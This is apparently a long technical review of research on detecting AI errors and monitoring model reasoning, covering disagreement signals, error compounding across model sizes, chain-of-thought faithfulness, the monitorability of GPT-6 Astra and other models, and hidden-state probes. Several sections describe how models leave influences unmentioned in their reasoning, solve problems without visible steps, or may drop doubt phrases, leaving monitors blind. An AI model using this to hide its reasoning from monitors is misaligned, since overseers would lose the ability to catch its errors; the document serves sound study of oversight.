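Chakrabarti calls the squared KL divergence "bias" and the variance "risk". The KL divergence is the cross-entropy between the two models minus the monitored model's entropy. That entropy therefore appears in the bias but not in the risk, and Chakrabarti concludes that a monitor can't determine the risk from the model's own probabilities.

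For example, suppose the monitored model gives two tokens 90% and 10%. Its entropy is 0.325 nats, whatever the reference model does.

| Reference model's probabilities | KL squared | Variance | Variance as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 0 | 0 | – |
| 80%, 20% | 0.001 | 0.06 | 98% |
| 50%, 50% | 0.14 | 0.43 | 76% |
| 10%, 90% | 3.09 | 1.74 | 36% |

The monitored model's entropy is the same in every row while the KL divergence changes, so entropy alone doesn't determine the bias or show whether the two models agree. Every signal computed from the monitored model alone has this limit, including signals from its hidden states. Such signals can still be useful if the model tends to be less certain where it disagrees with the reference.

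The variance also misses fully confident errors. If the model gives one token nearly all its probability, the variance is close to zero, however unlikely that token is under the reference. The disagreement then appears in the bias.

Chakrabarti found that the variance made up 31% of the squared disagreement for Qwen3-1.7B and 49% for Qwen3-14B, with Qwen3-32B as the reference. Both the variance and the squared KL divergence were smaller for the larger model, but the squared KL divergence fell by a greater proportion. This is partly arithmetic, because when two distributions nearly match, the KL divergence is about half the variance, and its square is negligible in comparison. The variance's share will therefore tend to rise for any model that moves closer to the reference, as the table shows.

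The divergence also depends on the choice of reference model. Just before a fabrication, the average KL divergence from Qwen3-14B was 0.95 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.29 for the 8-billion one. Measured against DeepSeek-V3, from another developer, it was 0.83 and 0.74. Matching the two vocabularies adds noise to the second comparison, but the contrast suggests that much of the improvement in the first comes from similarity between models in the same family. Such models may also have learned the same falsehoods, in which case both terms can be near zero for a false claim.

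### Errors at the start and end of an answer

Chakrabarti tested six sizes of Qwen3, two of OLMo 3 and three of Llama 3 on three benchmarks: biographies, long answers to factual questions (LongFact++), and descriptions of things that people had asked chatbots about. Claude split each answer into claims and checked them, using web search for the first two benchmarks and a fixed set of pages for the third. A statistical model then estimated the error rate at the start of an answer and how much it rose by the end. The table gives the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, and its last row is calculated from the other two.

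| Qwen3 parameters | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors at the start | 63% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 19% | 11% |
| Relative rise by the end | 14% | 49% | 87% | 97% | 82% | 153% |
| Errors at the end, approximately | 72% | 57% | 49% | 42% | 34% | 28% |

The paper's title is based on the middle row. In the other two rows, errors fall with every increase in model size. The largest model makes fewer errors at the end of an answer than the 1.7-billion-parameter model does at the start. Over whole answers, 75% of the largest model's claims had support, compared with 37% of the smallest model's.

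A model's initial error rate also limits how large the relative rise can be. The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation, comes from comparing a 6% rise for Qwen3-1.7B on biographies with a 230% rise for Qwen3-32B. The smaller model started with 90% of its claims wrong, so its error rate could not have risen by more than 11%.

Chakrabarti replies that position had a significant effect in 20 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, so the trend doesn't come from dividing by a small number. The result shows that errors become more common later in an answer, but not that they increase faster in larger models. Comparing odds avoids the ceiling. On LongFact++, moving from the start to the end of an answer multiplied the odds of an error by 1.5 for the smallest Qwen3 model, 2.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 2.7, 2.2 and 3.1 for the three larger ones. Degradation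 therefore increases between the smallest models, then mostly levels off.

### Whether one error causes the next

The paper also measures how often a wrong claim follows another wrong claim, using only answers that contain both right and wrong ones.

| Qwen3 parameters | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next claim wrong after a right one | 74% | 48% | 39% | 29% |
| Next claim wrong after a wrong one | 80% | 68% | 60% | 50% |
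| Ratio | 1.08 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.71 |

A wrong claim from a larger model is less likely to lead to another. The idea that bigger models "snowball" faster is based on the rising ratio, but the difference between the two rates stays at about 20 percentage points from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. Runs of errors also get shorter as models grow. For each fabrication that started a run, 6.0 more followed in the smallest model and 2.2 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

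A ratio above 1 also doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Suppose half the answers are on hard topics, where each claim has a 70% chance of being wrong, and half are on easier ones, where the chance is 30%. Even if no error influences another, the next claim is wrong 58% of the time after a wrong claim and 42% of the time after a right one, a ratio of 1.38. Restricting the test to answers that contain both right and wrong claims reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

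Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested whether an early error causes later ones in biographies written by GPT-4o. They changed the first sentence to include a false detail, such as the wrong birth date, and had the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy over all later sentences was slightly higher than without the change. Errors were weakly correlated with errors in the next claim, but not with errors in claims further on.

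Their results suggest instead that late errors occur because the model runs out of facts it knows well. When they asked for 400 words on one part of a person's life, accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points lower than when they split the 400 words between two parts. Adding up to about 450 words of earlier text on another topic made no difference. Running out of well-known facts could also explain the steep relative rise in errors in larger models, which have more of these facts to use first. However, a wrong birth date is a weak test of whether one error leads to the next, because few later sentences depend on it.

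*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that errors also concentrate near the end of long summaries. The source document supplies the facts for a summary, so running out of remembered facts can't explain every case.

Earlier errors have a much larger effect in repetitive tasks. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models translate DNA sequences letter by letter with a fixed rule. They corrupted or corrected letters that a model had already written, then had it write the next one again. Although the correct translation of a letter doesn't depend on earlier letters, corrupting those letters lowered the accuracy of the next one by more than correcting them raised it. The share of errors in the whole output mattered more than errors in the last ten letters. Length had a separate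 effect, nearly all of which had appeared after about 67 letters.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on the effect of model size. Models kept a running total over many turns, looking up each number in a list, and the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history. With a correct history, the largest models were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Wrong totals reduced the accuracy of every non-reasoning model tested, including models with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models were still vulnerable to their own earlier errors, but they completed much longer tasks because they made fewer of them.

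### Changing the model's probabilities

To test whether the variance causes fabrications, Chakrabarti reduced it while a model generated text. The reference model ran alongside, and when the monitored model gave unusually little probability to the token the reference model rated most likely, the software altered the monitored model's probabilities for two tokens of output. It made candidate tokens less likely if their $\delta$ was far from the average, while keeping the average fixed.

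Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the reference gives them 30%, 30% and 40%. Changing the model's probabilities to 50%, 45% and 5% keeps the average $\delta$ at 0.28 and lowers the variance from 0.40 to 0.26. The reference's most likely token falls from 10% to 5% in the model, so the method doesn't simply favor that token.

In six models from three families, this cut the rate of fabricated claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. For Qwen3-14B, the rate fell from 21.9% to 8.8%. These reductions are probably overstated, because Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results and had only about 20 answers from each Qwen3 and OLMo model. The direction of the effect is more certain, because every setting that reduced the variance also reduced fabrications, while settings meant to increase the variance didn't help the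 Qwen3 and OLMo models.

The experiment doesn't test lowering the temperature at the same points in the text, which would also suppress unlikely tokens but wouldn't need a reference model. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the result depends on disagreement with the reference.

Another test changed only the text between two consecutive fabrications and prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. But the researcher had selected only cases where the second claim was wrong, so having the model write it again would often give a better result by chance. After a wrong claim, Qwen3-8B's next claim was right about half the time anyway, and the change prevented only 33% to 39% of its second fabrications.

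### Whether a monitor misses the later errors

At the first fabrication in an answer, the model's token entropy and its disagreement with the reference, measured by the standard deviation of $\delta$, both jump. Entropy loses half its increase in less than one token, while disagreement takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens. The paper describes the risk as lasting up to 23 times longer, but the difference is a few tokens, fewer than most claims contain.

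Entropy also stays slightly raised after the error. For Qwen3-8B, it settled 11% above its level before the error, compared with 9% for the standard deviation of $\delta$. The three smaller models showed a larger gap in the same direction. By this measure, the error has at least as lasting an effect on the model's own uncertainty as on the disagreement that this uncertainty supposedly fails to reflect.

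Chakrabarti then found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on fabrications that followed another fabrication than on those that started a run. For Qwen3-8B, for example, it averaged 0.17 nats on the later fabrications and 0.26 on the first ones. A monitor with a fixed threshold would therefore flag fewer of the later fabrications.

This doesn't show that semantic entropy ranks errors less well, because the paper gives no scores for correct claims. An average of 0.17 would be a useful warning if correct claims averaged 0.05, but probably not if they also averaged 0.17. Similarly, average entropy on fabrications fell as the models grew, but it may have fallen just as much on correct claims. Chakrabarti says the paper doesn't claim to beat existing detectors and leaves a direct comparison to later work.

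Some of the drop may also come from how the paper adapts semantic entropy to single claims. The method sorts 25 other answers to the same prompt by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. If none of the 25 mentions the claim, they all fall into the last group and the entropy is zero, the same as if all 25 supported it. A detail invented to fit an earlier error is unlikely to appear in answers that don't contain that error. A monitor that counted supporting answers, as SelfCheckGPT in effect does, would treat that absence as a warning.

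Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, did score both right and wrong content. They had Claude check names, dates and other specific details in answers from two Llama models. Each table cell gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B, then Llama 3.3 70B.

| Signal | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
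| Perplexity | 0.76, 0.71 | 0.65, 0.64 | 0.90, 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.74, 0.71 | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.94, 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.91, 0.81 |

Output signals work better on the smaller model in all nine comparisons, which is stronger evidence that they decline with size than anything in Chakrabarti's paper. But the largest drops are on short trivia answers, so errors that build on each other can't be the main cause. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports a finding that fits these drops: larger models make far fewer of the errors that change from one sample to the next, which are the ones these signals catch. On long factual answers, semantic entropy even detected a greater share of fabrications from the larger model than from the smaller one (39% compared with 27%, at a 10% false-alarm rate).

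Mistakes in the labels could explain some of the decline on long answers. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling method caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. If labels were that noisy, a signal with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to score 0.68 for a model with a 30% error rate and 0.63 for one with a 15% error rate. The labels in the main test may have been more accurate. The two Llama models also had different post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

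Finding the wrong sentence within an answer is harder than finding a doubtful answer. Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models on tasks with one exact solution, such as matrix multiplication, to avoid labelling errors. When they compared items within the same answer, many models' confidence had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. Scoring whole lines worked better when they pooled results across answers. An operator might therefore do better to use token probabilities to choose which passage to check, then check every claim in it.

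For agents that search the web and write reports, checking early claims may be most useful. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examined Gemini and OpenAI systems and found that more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the early stage of the work. An open-source system had fewer of these early errors and more errors near the end.

### Models that reason before they answer

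Chakrabarti ran every model without written reasoning, which limits how far the results apply to current frontier models. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to those totals, which may be why the errors had no effect.

Reasoning doesn't help as much when the earlier error is in an attempt at the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models failed attempts at reasoning tasks, and performance dropped by 10% to 20%. The models' new solutions had errors similar in structure to those in the failed attempts. The effect didn't disappear even when a model correctly verified that an attempt had failed.

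A model's reliability on a clean prompt may also be a poor predictor of its reliability after an error. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured accuracy on the same spatial-reasoning problems with and without two earlier wrong answers in the conversation. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An operator who measures agreement by starting new conversations could therefore overestimate how reliable a model is in a conversation that already contains errors.

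Reasoning can also make the remaining errors harder to distinguish from correct answers by their confidence scores. Amit and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same size and architecture. Reasoning greatly improved accuracy and calibration, but AUROC fell by about 23% in relative terms. They computed confidence only from the final answer, so their test excluded any warning signs in the written reasoning.

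## Reading the model's written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal a wrong step or an unresolved doubt that doesn't appear in the final answer. This signal may be becoming less useful in newer models because they can solve harder problems without writing anything down. The evidence for such a decline is stronger than for any other output signal, but it mostly comes from comparing models that differ in design and training as well as size. When researchers have tested how well written reasoning helps a monitor predict errors or harmful replies, reasoning from larger models has helped about as much as reasoning from smaller ones.

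### What the reasoning adds to the answer

Suppose someone asks a model for 23 × 17 and it replies 381. A monitor with only the answer would have to redo the multiplication to find the mistake. If the model also writes that 23 × 10 is 230, that 23 × 7 is 151 and that the total is 381, the monitor can see that the second product should be 161.

Writing also lets a model do longer calculations. A model has to choose each token in a single pass through its layers. If a problem needs more steps than one pass allows, the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there. A monitor that reads the text then sees steps the model needed to solve the problem.

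### Faithful reasoning and informative reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines reasoning as faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. A monitor often needs the reasoning only to be informative, meaning that the text helps it work out whether the answer is right or what the model is about to do.

Written reasoning can be informative without being faithful. A model might recall that 23 × 17 is 391 and then write out a correct calculation. The calculation didn't produce the answer, but a reader can still use it to confirm the answer. Faithful reasoning can also give a monitor almost nothing to check, as when a model picks option B without working through the problem and writes "B looks right".

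*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures something close to informativeness. It uses a language model to score two properties of the reasoning: legibility, whether a person can follow it, and coverage, whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Neither property requires the written reasoning to be the real cause of the answer. The reasoning of several frontier models on difficult benchmarks scored highly. These scores describe how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues recommend separate stress tests for models that might try to evade monitoring.

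### The citation behind the claim about size

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar and colleagues base their hypothesis about model size partly on the claim that larger models' written reasoning can be less faithful. Their only citation for this claim is "Chen et al., 2025", which appears to be *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. That paper tests whether models mention the hints they use.

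Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If a model answered B without the hint and C with it, the hint had probably changed the answer. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. They used six kinds of hint and corrected for answers that changed to the hinted option by chance.

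On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would therefore have missed most of the hints that influenced these answers.

The experiment compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same developers, and the reasoning models mentioned hints more often. It can't show whether size matters, because it didn't compare larger and smaller versions of the same model. In one pair, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3, both models have the same number of parameters, so post-training must explain the difference. Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on right answers made a model mention hints more often at first, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, the harder question set.

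A hint is also easy for a model to leave out of its text. Copying a professor's answer takes no intermediate steps, so the model doesn't need to mention it. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would omit a step that it needed to write down to solve the problem.

### Comparing models of different sizes

Lanham and colleagues did compare sizes, two years earlier. They first tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model reasoned for about four sentences on average, and the researchers then interfered with that text in four ways:

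- They **cut the reasoning short** and asked for an answer straight away.
- They **inserted a mistake** into one sentence and had the model continue from there.
- They **reworded the reasoning** without changing its meaning.
- They **replaced it with dots**, which gave the model extra tokens to compute with but no content.

If the answer stays the same when the reasoning stops early or contains a mistake, the model probably didn't depend on that reasoning. The table gives a score for each of these two tests on five of the question sets. A score of zero means the answer never changed, and a higher score means the model relied more on the reasoning.

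| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Cutting it short | Inserting a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its reasoning far more for algebra than for school science. Logic questions ranked second on both tests of reliance, even though reasoning hardly improved the model's answers to them. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and dots in its place brought no gain. When reasoning did help this model, the benefit seems to have come from the meaning of the words.

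To compare model sizes, the researchers used a simpler measure, how often a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. They applied it to one family of models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. On seven of the eight sets of questions, the model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. On six of them, it did so more often than any other model, including the smaller ones, which gained little or no accuracy from reasoning.

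The researchers also tested the models on sums with two to sixteen numbers, where they could control the difficulty. Larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without written steps, and each model was more likely to do so on easier sums. This fits the explanation that a model stops depending on written steps once it can do the task without them.

Because the models share a family and a type of post-training, this is better evidence about the effect of size than most comparisons of released models. But it measures whether a model needs its written reasoning, which isn't quite the same as whether that reasoning is faithful. A large model may go through the same steps internally and then write them down accurately. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's real process to compare with the text.

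Accuracy also limits how high the measure can go. If a model gets 96% of questions right both with and without reasoning, its answer can change on at most 8% of them, however faithful the reasoning is. This limit can't explain the whole trend, because on MMLU the largest model could have changed its answer on up to 61% of questions. Still, the largest model's reasoning mattered least on the three sets of science questions it answered most accurately, where a monitor would have the fewest errors to find.

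Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern with difficulty. Both of their reasoning models mentioned hints less often on the harder set of questions, whereas Lanham and colleagues found that models relied less on their reasoning for easier tasks. The two papers use "faithful" differently. Chen and colleagues measure whether a model discloses an influence on its answer, while Lanham and colleagues measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning.

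### A replication with open models

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison with three families of open models. In Llama 2, reasoning made less difference to the answers as the models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the Pythia models, reliance on reasoning rose and then fell with size, as Lanham and colleagues had found, but it peaked at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. The FLAN-T5 models showed no particular trend.

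Bentham and colleagues noticed that weak models often favour one letter whatever the question is. Such a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it looks unfaithful when it is really just biased. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model still chose the same letter without reasoning. They then divided the original score by this number:

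$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by reasoning}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}$$

After this correction, the weak models looked more faithful, and the rise and fall in the Pythia family mostly flattened, but the decline in Llama 2 remained. Accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score, so Bentham and colleagues doubt that the score measures faithfulness at all.

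Some of that correlation comes from the correction itself. A model that always answers "A" gives the same letter with and without reasoning, and again after shuffling, so it scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1. A model that gets every four-option question right also gives the same answer with and without reasoning. But after a random shuffle, the right option keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so this model scores 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. So the corrected score tends to rise with accuracy even if nothing else about the reasoning changes.

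Accuracy explained only 2.5% of the variation in the original score, but this doesn't show that the original measure is sound. Models that favour one answer letter and models that know the answer both score high on it, which would hide a link with accuracy. Both papers still support the claim that, in some model families, once models are good enough at a task, larger ones depend less on their written reasoning to do it. This is a narrower claim than one about faithfulness.

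### How much a monitor can infer

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* tests how well a monitor can use a model's written reasoning. In its 13 evaluations, which span 24 environments, a monitor reads a model's output and tries to identify something about the model's behaviour. In some, the researchers change the prompt and the monitor has to recognise that the change affected the answer, as in the hint experiments. In others, the monitor has to tell which method the model used, or whether the final output has a particular property.

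The score is the share of positive cases the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of negative cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags cases at random scores at most 0.25. Unlike precision, this score doesn't directly depend on how common the behaviour is, so it is suitable for comparing models that misbehave at different rates.

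OpenAI found that most frontier models were fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor. Longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier, and reading the reasoning was more effective than reading only the model's actions. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale OpenAI tested.

A small model reasoning at length was easier to monitor than an equally capable large model reasoning briefly. This supports a version of the claim that monitoring becomes less reliable as models grow, because at equal ability the larger model leaves less text for the monitor to read. An operator can therefore make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that reasons at greater length, though this takes more computation. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the new reasoning also helped, as did letting a weak monitor reason for longer.

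Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) compared models within families in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*. They collected the reasoning of seven models in response to prompts that included malicious requests. Other language models then read the reasoning and predicted whether the final reply would be harmful. The table shows the AUROC of these predictions for two families.

| Model reading the reasoning | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
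|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The readers' performance shows no steady trend with the size of the monitored model. One reader does somewhat better on the largest Qwen3 model than on the smallest, another does slightly worse, and the third hardly changes. The margins of error are 0.03 to 0.04 for Qwen3 and 0.06 to 0.08 for Gemma, so chance could explain most of these differences.

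The monitored model's family mattered more than its size, since every reader did worse on both Gemma models than on any of the Qwen3 models. As a reader, Qwen3-Next-80B beat the smaller Qwen3-8B on all seven monitored models, by between 0.02 and 0.13. Even a perfect reader would sometimes misjudge the final reply, because the reasoning didn't match the reply's harmfulness in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

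### Problems that models solve without writing

If larger models need their written reasoning less, it is useful to measure how much they can do without it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in several frontier models before their release by giving them mathematics problems to answer without writing any working. It measured each problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need to solve it.

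The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). The best model AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of the time the models took.

This is direct evidence for one part of the *DRIFT* hypothesis, that newer and more capable models do more computation that doesn't appear in the text. For problems in the 6-to-40-minute range, earlier models had to write out steps that a monitor could read, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't have to. It still needs to write out steps for longer problems. 凤凰网 reports that AISI thinks monitoring remains useful, particularly for behaviour that requires long reasoning.

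The measurement doesn't show that size caused the change. GPT-6 Astra's reported looped design could also explain it, and OpenAI found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. To separate the effects of size and architecture, someone would have to run AISI's test on models of several sizes with the same architecture and training.

A model that can skip the steps may still write them out in ordinary use, just as a person who can multiply 23 by 17 mentally may still write out the working. Post-training largely determines how much a model writes. AISI's figures show how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, but how much a monitor misses depends on how much the model actually leaves out.

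*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected when it warned of the problem in May 2026. Models can sometimes shape what they write, so the problem is not limited to unwritten computation.

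Developers' own tests also show that recent models are harder to monitor. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found a marked drop in how well monitors could use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and that Google DeepMind acknowledges Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. These results are less reassuring than those in *Monitoring Monitorability* a year earlier. But they compare successive releases, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

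The decline also matters more for some errors than for others. If a model solves a long problem without writing out its steps, nobody can see a mistake in one of them. But recalling a birth date takes no intermediate steps, so a wrong date was never likely to show up as a mistake in the reasoning. *DRIFT* is about factual errors like this, and AISI's mathematics test has little bearing on them. To catch them, a monitor has to look for signs of doubt rather than mistakes in the reasoning.

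### Counting signs of doubt

Pandey and colleagues developed a monitor that looks for such signs. *SELFDOUBT* counts two kinds of phrase in the reasoning. Hedges, such as "maybe" or "not sure", express doubt, and checks, such as "let me verify", suggest that the model is trying to resolve it. With $h$ hedges and $v$ checks, the score is

$$\text{hedge-to-verify ratio}=\frac{h}{v+1}$$

A response with six hedges and no checks scores 6, and one with six hedges and two checks scores 2. Higher scores mean more unresolved doubt. Models express doubt in different words, so the researchers compile separate phrase lists for each model from 90 of its responses. They don't need to know which answers were right to do this.

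The full method combines this ratio with the confidence the model states after its answer. It puts the two on a common scale and adds them, so a response looks doubtful if it has many unresolved hedges, low stated confidence or both.

Pandey and colleagues tested four open models whose complete reasoning they had. The combined score's AUROC rose from 0.77 for the smallest model to 0.84 for the largest, which seems to contradict the claim that larger models' text is a poorer guide. The table shows each part of the score separately, averaged over the same three sets of multiple-choice questions, with the length of the reasoning for comparison.

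| Signal | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Stated confidence | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Length of reasoning | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The rise comes almost entirely from stated confidence. The ratio has no consistent trend, falling slightly between the two Qwen3 models and rising slightly between the two gpt-oss models. For Qwen3 4B, the ratio works better alone than in combination, because stated confidence is such a weak signal for that model. For gpt-oss 120B, adding the ratio to stated confidence improves the AUROC by only 0.003.

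In the comparison from 4 to 120 billion parameters, the smaller models also come from a different developer than the larger ones. The combined score improves with size by 0.01 in one family and 0.05 in the other, on tests of 180 to 300 questions each. These results are weak evidence that written reasoning becomes a better guide as models grow, but they count against a steep decline. Phrases of doubt were about as useful for ranking the largest model's errors as the smallest model's.

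Across seven models, including three closed ones, 96.1% of responses without any hedges were right, compared with about 80% of all responses. Larger models did not do worse on these unhedged responses. Qwen3 4B was right in 90% of them and Qwen3 14B in 96%, though the 4B model gave only 31. The two gpt-oss models were right in 96% and 97%, and about a quarter to a third of their responses contained no hedges.

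Pandey and colleagues examined the 54 unhedged responses that the tests had marked wrong. They attributed 30 to grading problems and 16 to ambiguous questions, which left eight clear errors and raised the estimated accuracy to 99.4%. That estimate is probably too high, because they didn't check the 1,330 responses marked right for wrong answers. The eight clear errors are the kind a monitor most needs to catch, but neither part of the score would have flagged them, because they contained no hedges and the models' average stated confidence in them was 98%.

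The method depends on having the model's actual reasoning, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the providers gave outsiders only summaries. The ratio's average AUROC was 0.73 on these summaries, compared with 0.77 on complete reasoning. More than half of Claude's summaries contained no hedges, and 98% of the answers in those cases were right. Only seven of Gemini's 775 summaries contained no hedges, and three of those seven answers were marked wrong.

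Post-training could weaken the signal at any model size. If a developer rewards a confident style, a model may stop writing "maybe" without becoming more accurate. If it learns to write "let me verify" out of habit, the phrase no longer indicates a real check. Pandey and colleagues did not test for either change. They also used only multiple-choice questions, so it is unknown how well the phrases would identify errors in essays, programs or other open-ended work.

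## What hidden states reveal that the output does not

A model's hidden states may contain signs of doubt that never appear in its written reasoning. Researchers look for these signs with probes, small classifiers that estimate from a hidden state whether an answer is right. With enough labelled examples, probes usually detect errors better than output signals do. There is little evidence that this advantage grows with model size. In the few studies that allow a comparison within one model family, the advantage stays flat or shrinks as models get larger.

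### How to train a probe

The researcher has a model answer several hundred or several thousand questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then trains a probe to look for a pattern in the saved numbers that separates right answers from wrong ones, and tests it on questions that were not used in training.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability:

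$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and training the probe gave them weights of 0.8 and 0.5, with a constant of −0.3. The weighted sum plus the constant is 0.8, so the probe estimates a 69% chance that the answer is right. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and the weights define a direction in the space of hidden states.

A probe that reads the hidden state at the last token of the question can run before the model has written anything. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained such probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The probes could often predict whether the model would abstain, break a required format or settle on a particular answer after reasoning, and fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough. But they could not predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong. Ashok and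 May suggest that this requires knowledge the model lacks.

### What would show a widening gap

To show that the gap between probes and output signals widens as models grow, an experimenter would use both to score the same answers in several sizes of one model family with the same post-training. The difference between the two AUROCs would have to increase with size.

Some of a probe's lead over output signals may also come from labels rather than from the hidden states, because a probe learns from labelled answers, while average log-probability and semantic entropy use no labels. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same labels that sees only text and token probabilities. The judge that Hayes and colleagues trained for *Pinocchio* shows how much training on labels can help a monitor that reads only text.

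The result also depends on how much of the output the monitor uses. A model computes its logits from the last hidden state with one matrix multiplication, and the vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. The full list of logits therefore preserves nearly everything in that state, and mainly lacks information that the model dropped in earlier layers. Most output signals reduce the list to one number, such as the probability of the chosen token, and discard the rest.

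### The detector in DRIFT

Bhatnagar and colleagues trained their detector on four sets of questions: trivia, Google searches (NQ-Open), questions about named people and things (WebQuestions), and professional multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro). The model wrote one answer to each question, and GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The detector is a transformer with 4 to 30 million parameters that reads the hidden states of a single layer. It adds less than 0.1% to the computation needed for one token.

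One version reads only the question, and another also reads the answer. The table gives their AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Signal | Trivia | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Detector, question only | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Detector, question and answer | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

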